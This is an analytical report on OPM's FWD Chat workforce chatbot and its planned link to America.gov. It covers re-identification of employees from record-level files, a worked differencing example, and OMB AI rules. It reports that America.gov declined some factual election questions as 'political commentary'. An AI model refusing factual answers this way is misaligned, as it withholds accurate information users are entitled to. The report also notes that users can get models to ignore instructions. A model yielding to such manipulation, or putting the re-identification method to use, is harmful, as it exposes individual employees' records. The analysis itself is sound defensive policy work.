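There is no sign that the problem affected FWD Chat. The Power BI dashboards were risky because their datasets could contain more than their charts displayed. FWD Chat queries records that OPM already offers for download, so it should have nothing extra to expose, even if someone tricked the model into ignoring its instructions.

This protection would weaken if OPM gave the chatbot more data. For example, if OPM connected it to payroll records so that it could answer questions about administrative leave, the database would contain each employee's leave, and only software would keep users from seeing it. Telling the model not to reveal individual records would be a poor safeguard, because users can sometimes get a language model to ignore its instructions. Loading only monthly totals for each agency would be much safer.

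### How a row without a name can identify someone

OPM says on its download page that the record-level files contain no personally identifiable information. The files have no names or Social Security numbers, but a combination of ordinary facts can still single a person out.

Imagine a federal agency called the Bureau of Lakes. Someone knows that a neighbor in Montana works there as a librarian and is 62 years old. They could narrow down the Employment file like this:

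| Filters | Rows left |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Lakes | 1,200 |
| Bureau of Lakes, librarian | 14 |
| Bureau of Lakes, librarian, Montana | 4 |
| Bureau of Lakes, librarian, Montana, aged 60 to 64 | 1 |

The last row must be the neighbor's if the file is complete and the neighbor's details are correct. It also gives the neighbor's salary, grade, education and years of service. If the neighbor left, a matching row in the Separations file might show whether they resigned or the agency terminated them.

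This is called re-identification, and it works because there are many combinations of traits. The unofficial *OPM Federal Workforce Data Portal* lists 331 subagencies, 511 occupations and 11 age brackets. With 50 states, that makes about 93 million combinations for roughly two million employees. Most combinations are empty, and many employees share theirs with hundreds of others. The only librarian of a certain age in a small office is easier to single out than a nurse at a large veterans' hospital.

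Re-identification was possible before FWD Chat, but it usually required software that could open a file with two million rows. With a chatbot, a user may only need to ask for the average salary of the bureau's librarians in Montana aged 60 to 64. If only one person fits that description, the answer is that person's salary.

Statistical agencies often refuse to publish figures for very small groups. OPM's release notes do not mention such a limit for FWD Chat, and a limit alone would not be enough. Even if the chatbot refused questions about fewer than three people, a user could work out one person's salary from two permitted questions. For example, if the four librarians in Montana earn $90,000 on average and the three under 60 earn $88,000 on average, the salaries total $360,000 for the four and $264,000 for the three, so the fourth librarian earns $96,000.

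Limiting the chatbot would also leave the same row in the download file. To protect the neighbor properly, OPM would have to make the file less detailed, for example by using wider age brackets or rounding salaries, which would make it less useful to researchers. Haddad's newsworthy finding that the government had hired only one food inspector in eight months also describes one real person.

### What is already public about federal employees

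Some of the information in the neighbor's row is public by law. A federal regulation, 5 CFR 293.311 (eCFR, *Availability of information*), lets the public obtain the names of most current and former federal employees, along with their job titles, grades, salaries, workplaces and position descriptions.

OPM and other agencies generally do not release a list of employees if the criteria used to select the names would reveal more than these facts and clearly invade the employees' privacy. For instance, a list of everyone an agency dismissed during probation might contain only names, but it would reveal that those people were dismissed.

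The regulation makes re-identification less harmful in one way, since the neighbor's salary was already public, but it also makes re-identification easier. Someone could take a public list of names, job titles and salaries and look for the same titles and salaries in OPM's files. A unique match would connect a name to an age bracket, an education level and years of service, none of which the regulation makes public.

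### OPM's release rules

Under its *Public Data Release Policy* (2024), OPM generally withholds details such as date of birth, race, gender, disability, health plan, veterans' preference and performance rating when it releases an employee's name. It may also withhold these details from records without names if they could help identify the employee.

OPM can also withhold pay information if it would reveal something else, such as a performance rating. For example, if an agency gives a fixed bonus to everyone with the top rating, anyone who knows the bonus can work out the rating. The regulation treats performance bonuses as public, but OPM's policy is generally to withhold cash awards based on ratings.

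The rules are stricter for sensitive work. The policy lists agencies such as the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and occupations including police officer, nuclear engineer and criminal investigator. For employees of the listed agencies in the Washington area, OPM gives the workplace as "Washington, D.C.", even if they work in a Virginia suburb. For those who work elsewhere, it removes the metropolitan area, locality pay area and "adjusted basic pay", but still gives base pay and total compensation. OPM refers requests for individual records on Defense Department employees to that department, which has its own security policy.

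These rules explain some of the gaps that affect FWD Chat's answers about pay and location. They also protect people unevenly. A criminal investigator gets much more protection than a librarian, even when the librarian is easier to single out.

#### Dismissed probationary employees

The policy is also a likely reason FWD Chat could not count the probationary employees dismissed in 2025. OPM generally does not release the codes for several adverse actions, including removals, suspensions and these dismissals (action code 385).

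OPM could publish the total and still protect individuals. Under the same policy, it releases summary figures unless they would allow someone to identify individual employees. A government-wide count in the thousands would identify nobody, but a breakdown by agency and month might if a small agency had dismissed only one person, so OPM could leave out the smallest groups.

#### Workplaces by city

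OPM wrote the policy in December 2024, before it built the new website. At the time, users could filter its public data by state but not by city or metropolitan area. In July 2026, OPM added a definition of "duty station city" to the data dictionary for its public files, which suggests that the files now give a city for at least some employees.

If so, re-identification is easier than it was when OPM wrote the policy. The Bureau of Lakes might have four librarians in Montana but only one in Missoula, so someone could identify the neighbor without knowing their age.

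#### The October change to union data

On the day it released FWD Chat, OPM also tightened its redaction of employees' bargaining unit status in the public files. A bargaining unit is a group of employees that a union can represent. The status column now follows the same redaction rules as the columns for the unit's code and description.

OPM did not explain the change, but there is a good reason to treat related columns alike. If a file hides an employee's unit but still gives their status, a reader may be able to use the status to narrow down the unit.

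OPM applied the new rule to files going back to January 2010, but it can't change copies people had already downloaded. Its API also lets users request particular versions of a file, so people may still be able to get the status column as it was before October, unless OPM has removed the older versions.

### The privacy assessment from 2019

Federal agencies publish privacy impact assessments, which describe the personal information a system holds, the risks and the safeguards. OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Enterprise Human Resources Integration Data Warehouse (EHRI DW)* (2019) covers the database that supplies the public files. Employees cannot opt out of this database, which contains names, Social Security numbers, home addresses and performance appraisals.

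Most of the safeguards apply to people with access to the database. OPM gives them only the information they need for their jobs, keeps logs, and checks for unusual activity. Other agencies that receive record-level data from OPM's statistics office must agree not to republish identifying information. These measures don't prevent re-identification from public files, which anyone can download without an agreement.

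The assessment also covers FedScope, the old public website. OPM acknowledged that FedScope's users could "drill down to an individual level" but said that none of the data were individually identifiable. The assessment's discussion of information sharing does not address whether someone could identify a person by combining several fields.

By July 2026, OPM's *Privacy Program* page listed assessments for EHRI and "OPM AI Services", but none under the name Federal Workforce Data. OPM may not have needed a separate assessment for a website that it considers free of personal information. But the 2019 assessment predates the record-level API and the chatbot, so it could not cover how much easier they make it to search for one person.

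FWD Chat also raises a privacy question for its users. According to its general web notice, last updated in January 2026, OPM records visitors' internet addresses and the information they request. The notice does not mention chatbots or how long OPM keeps the questions people type. Someone checking their own record could reveal their agency, job, workplace and age in a single question, so leaving out at least one of these details is safer.

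## The planned integration with America.gov

OPM plans to connect FWD Chat to America.gov, the federal government's general AI chatbot. Adam Starr told FedScoop about the plan in October 2026, but OPM has not given a date or explained how the connection would work. The connection could bring OPM's figures to people who have never heard of its statistics website, but it could also separate those figures from the query and warnings that users need to check them.

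### What America.gov offers

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, eight days before FWD Chat opened. According to Scribner's *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (2026), the National Design Studio built the site and the General Services Administration (GSA) operates it. The studio is a White House team that Trump created by executive order in August 2025. Its purpose is to improve how federal services look and work, online and in person, and to reduce duplicate spending on design, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

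Visitors type a question into a chat box and get an AI-generated reply with links to official pages. They don't need an account. They can also ask questions aloud in English, Spanish or French, or upload a PDF from an agency and ask about it (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*).

The site draws on about 29,000 government websites. It doesn't prominently name its AI models, but Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, has said it uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

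For now, America.gov only provides information. Users can find out how early they can claim Social Security retirement benefits and where to apply, but they can't file the application through the site. According to the site, users will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. Its examples include enrolling in Medicare, applying for a passport and finding a federal job.

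America.gov appears to work like chatbots that search the web. If its sources include OPM's statistics website, it may already be able to answer simple workforce questions, but not ones that need a count nobody has published. FWD Chat can produce such counts.

A connection to OPM's data could also help with questions that official pages do answer. OPM publishes a new headcount every month, so a chatbot that searches for "number of federal employees" could find an outdated figure and still link to its official source.

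### What the executive order requires

At the launch, Trump signed an executive order that requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the new website, according to Robles (2026) in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*. The order, number 14432, is titled "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov".

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub* summarizes the order's main terms. GSA, the National Design Studio and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must set up a single portal for government services. People will sign in through Login.gov, the government's shared account system. The order excludes tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service and the services of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Integration must also comply with the Privacy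 Act, which limits how agencies use and share records about individuals.

The government has 90 days to work out the procedure, which would put the deadline at 28 December 2026. Agencies must then connect their online services and protect users' personal data. These details come from *Трамп запускает единое цифровое окно* ("Trump launches a single digital window"), an article on a Russian state news site (Tyulyubaeva, 2026).

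The order does not exclude OPM, but it may not require the agency to connect FWD Chat to America.gov. The order describes America.gov as a portal for people seeking federal information or services, but the duty to connect seems to apply only to services. FWD Chat reports statistics, which is closer to providing information. OPM's job site, USAJOBS, is much more clearly a service.

#### When users have to sign in

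Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) points out that the order makes Login.gov the portal's sign-in system, while speakers at the launch stressed that nobody needs to sign in. Both can be true if people can ask questions anonymously but must identify themselves to apply for something.

OMB's Login.gov policy makes a similar distinction. In *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, OMB director Vought (2026) told agencies on 31 August to use Login.gov for online services that require the public to sign in. Agencies had been using different systems, so people needed several accounts and the government sometimes paid to verify the same person more than once. FWD Chat is open to anyone, so the policy gives OPM no reason to add a sign-in.

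Integration could still make workforce questions less anonymous. A federal employee might sign in to America.gov to renew a passport and then, in the same chat, ask how many people their own agency dismissed last month. America.gov could avoid this by sending OPM only the question, without the user's name or account.

### The dispute over political answers

On its first day, America.gov contradicted Trump on several subjects. It answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and its account of the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol conflicted with Trump's. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted a screenshot of the election answer with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration."

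The next day, some users got a refusal. The news site Axios and the news agency AFP both tested the chatbot. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, describes the Axios tests, and The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) carries AFP's report. They got these results when they asked about the 2020 election:

| When | Who asked | Result |
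|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 29 September | Axios and other news outlets | Biden won |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | Declined |
| Wednesday | An Axios editor in New Jersey | Declined |
| Wednesday | An Axios journalist in northwest Arkansas | Biden won, 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| Wednesday | AFP | Declined |
| Wednesday afternoon | Lotz again | Biden won |

In its refusals, the chatbot described the question as a request for political commentary. But it did not avoid every politically sensitive subject. When AFP asked on Wednesday about Trump's claim that the country had the "worst inflation" ever under Biden, the chatbot replied that official price data did not support the claim.

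#### Explanations for the change

The White House told news outlets that updates to America.gov would continue, with the aim of providing "the most accurate and reliable federal information." It did not say whether anyone had changed how the chatbot handled political questions. GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot did not reveal its instructions when asked.

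David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, gave Axios several innocent explanations. A factual question about an election may be close to the point at which the model refuses a question as too political, so whether it answers could depend on chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. And America.gov stores some replies for up to two hours, so a user could get a reply generated earlier for someone else.

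Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, also considered chance a possible cause, but warned that the guardrails might be pushing the answers toward the views of the president or the president's party.

The published tests are too few to settle the matter. If the chatbot randomly declined a quarter of requests, five people would still all get an answer about 24 percent of the time, so Tuesday's answers don't prove that the settings were different then. Stored replies make the tests even less informative, because several people could have received copies of the same refusal.

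The chatbot gave its original answer again on Wednesday afternoon. Someone could have added a restriction and then removed it, or Lotz could have received a different reply by chance. It is not publicly known which model wrote each reply, what instructions it had, or whether anyone changed those instructions between Tuesday and Wednesday, though a dated record of changes would show the last of these.

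#### Why this matters for workforce data

Questions about the federal workforce can sound political too. "How many federal workers has Trump fired?" names the president and uses a loaded verb, but it is also a request for a number. FWD Chat could give the number of terminations and explain that the figure doesn't show who ordered them. But if America.gov declined the question as political commentary, FWD Chat would never receive it.

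The inflation answer suggests that America.gov can handle such questions when there is an official figure. But if a connected chatbot sometimes declined, users could easily think OPM was withholding the number. OPM would also lose useful information, since Starr wants to use unanswered questions to decide what to improve.

### Three ways to connect the chatbots

OPM's release notes up to 23 November list no connection to America.gov. The analysis below compares three designs OPM and GSA could choose, but neither agency has said it is considering any of them.

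Suppose that someone asks America.gov, "How many people did the Peace Corps hire last year?"

#### A link to FWD Chat

America.gov could recognize this as a workforce question and link to FWD Chat, perhaps with the question already filled in. FWD Chat would write the query, and the user could open the panel that shows it. The user would also be on OPM's website, which has release notes and a data-quality page, although it is unknown whether FWD Chat itself warns users about missing records.

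If America.gov sent users to OPM's chatbot, OPM would clearly be responsible for any wrong numbers, and GSA would only have to send people to the right place. But users would have to switch chatbots, and some would probably give up. The portal is meant to replace 29,000 websites and is supposed to make such switching unnecessary.

#### Handing over the question

America.gov could send the question to FWD Chat and display the answer in the same conversation. This would be more convenient, but a second model could change the meaning twice, once when it sends the question and again when it presents the answer.

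For example, America.gov's model might rewrite the question as "Peace Corps new hires, calendar year 2025" before sending it to FWD Chat. FWD Chat could answer the rewritten question correctly, with a query that matched it. But the user may have meant the fiscal year and wanted to include transfers. The user would need to see both the rewritten question and the query to notice the mismatch.

America.gov could also change FWD Chat's answer when relaying it to the user. If FWD Chat replied, "The Peace Corps recorded 40 accessions in calendar year 2025, including 6 transfers," America.gov might shorten this to "The Peace Corps hired 40 people last year." The number would still be correct, but the user would no longer know that it counted accessions, including transfers.

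OPM would be responsible for the query and the original answer, and GSA for any rewording. To find the cause of an error, the agencies would need a record of the question and answer at each step. That record would hold more of what users typed, so the agencies would need to limit how long they keep it.

#### Calling OPM's data directly

America.gov could also get the data directly from OPM's API instead of through FWD Chat. America.gov's own model would then choose the dataset and write the query or program. GSA would be responsible for mistakes in that step, and OPM would be responsible for the data.

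This design would let America.gov combine OPM's figures with another agency's, for instance to compare the number of employees at the Department of Agriculture with the department's budget. It could also combine the Employment and Separations data, which FWD Chat can't yet do.

But OPM has spent months testing and adjusting a chatbot for these particular files, and GSA would have to repeat much of that work for America.gov unless OPM shared its instructions and definitions. A description of the dataset made a large difference in Necula's test with European statistics.

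GSA would also need to keep up with OPM's revisions. The Employment files are so large that America.gov would probably store a copy instead of downloading one for every question. If GSA had copied the June 2026 file in August and never replaced it, America.gov would have kept leaving out about 83,000 Department of War employees after OPM added them.

#### What the user would see

| Design | Would the user see the query? | Would the user see warnings about the data? | Who would answer for an error? |
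|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Yes, in FWD Chat | Yes, on OPM's website, but perhaps not in the answer | OPM |
| Hand-over | Only if America.gov displayed it | Only if OPM sent them and America.gov displayed them | OPM for the query, GSA for any rewording |
| Direct call | Only if GSA built its own display | Only if GSA added them | GSA for the query, OPM for the data |

A hand-over could work well if America.gov sent the user's exact words to OPM and displayed the answer unchanged, with the query, any warnings and a link to the same result on OPM's website. While FWD Chat is still a beta with no published accuracy test, just linking to the tool would be more cautious, because GSA could send people there without presenting its answers as America.gov's own.

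Stored replies would need attention in either case. The statistics are monthly, so a two-hour-old reply would rarely be out of date, but an incorrect one could reach many people in that time, and correcting the query in FWD Chat would not correct the copy on America.gov.

The agencies would also have to share feedback. Users can rate replies on America.gov, and those ratings presumably go to GSA. OPM would need to see the ratings for workforce data answers to know when users had found a mistake.

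### The rules for "high-impact" AI

OMB sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memo on AI governance created a "high-impact" category for uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies may still use AI in these ways, but they must take extra precautions, such as testing it before deployment.

OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for what an agency does. These uses include decisions about applications for federal services and about federal employment. Officials can still conclude that a particular tool is not high-impact.

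#### How OPM reads the rule

On 27 August 2026, OPM sent agencies its own reading of the rule for hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM considered four uses and found that none is high-impact in most cases:

- writing job announcements
- evaluating applicants
- reviewing files before a job offer
- analyzing hiring metrics

OPM argued that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's review provides its own justification. OPM added that human oversight alone is not enough to exempt a tool. Starr wrote that the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies that had treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

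Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But Anex-Ries was concerned about AI that assesses, summarizes and recommends applicants. Such a tool can strongly influence who gets a job, even though an official makes the final decision, but OPM's reading would not require the agency to take the extra precautions. Other agencies have used similar reasoning in their public lists of AI uses.

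The strength of OPM's argument depends on how thorough the review is. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them, and an official carefully reads the top 20 applications. The official has independently reviewed those 20, but the ranking may be the only reason the other 380 were rejected. The tool would then seem to be a principal basis for rejecting them, even under OPM's own test.

#### Statistics and benefits

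A question about how many people left the Department of Agriculture would almost certainly fall outside the category, because the answer does not determine anything about an individual. It could still contribute to a decision, for example if a manager used a department's departure rate to plan hiring, but the manager would normally check the figure and consider other evidence. Such figures are similar to the hiring metrics in OPM's memo.

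If America.gov's model decided whether an applicant qualified for a benefit, and the agency acted on that decision, the use would be presumed high-impact. If the chatbot only copied the applicant's answers into a form for an official to review, GSA could reasonably argue that the use was not high-impact.

In a harder case between these two, someone asks whether they can claim a benefit, the chatbot wrongly tells them they are ineligible, and they never apply. No official reviews the mistake because there is no application. OMB's test concerns the basis for an agency's action, and here the agency has taken no action, although the person has lost money they were entitled to. GSA would be wise to test such answers as carefully as high-impact AI, however it classifies them.

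If the chatbot is integrated with America.gov, the same chat box would handle statistics and benefits, so it would make sense to classify the risk of each use separately. Treating the whole website as low-risk because it reports headcounts would leave applicants with too little protection, while applying every precaution to a question about the size of the Peace Corps would slow OPM down for little gain.

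### The rules on truth and neutrality

In December 2025, OMB also issued guidelines for the language models that the government buys. Their principles come from a July 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Greenberg Traurig, the order requires agencies to adopt guidelines based on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" and to update their contracts.

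Under the order, truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means it should not manipulate its answers to favor an ideology. The principles apply to the models that agencies procure, not to companies' other AI products.

The truth-seeking and neutrality principles are easy to combine for a workforce statistic. An answer about the September 2026 headcount should give the number and mention the missing Department of War records, without calling the recent decline a disaster or a triumph. OPM's rule against commentary in FWD Chat already covers much of the neutrality principle, but the truth-seeking principle also requires warnings about missing data.

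The election question shows how a clumsy attempt at neutrality can conflict with truth-seeking. Official records show that Biden won, so declining to say so is a poor way to be neutral. Declining to say how many people left the government, on the grounds that the cuts were controversial, would be the same mistake.

It is less clear how the principles apply to instructions an agency writes for a model. The order works largely through contracts with vendors, but an agency can make a neutral model one-sided by telling it which subjects to avoid. Outsiders would need to see the instructions to check for this, and America.gov's are not public.

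For a benefits application, accuracy matters more than political neutrality. A chatbot explaining how to apply for food assistance should not comment on whether the program is too generous, but a wrong deadline or income limit would harm the applicant more. Contract terms may help an agency hold its vendor responsible for such errors, but they are unlikely to restore a benefit to someone who applied too late.
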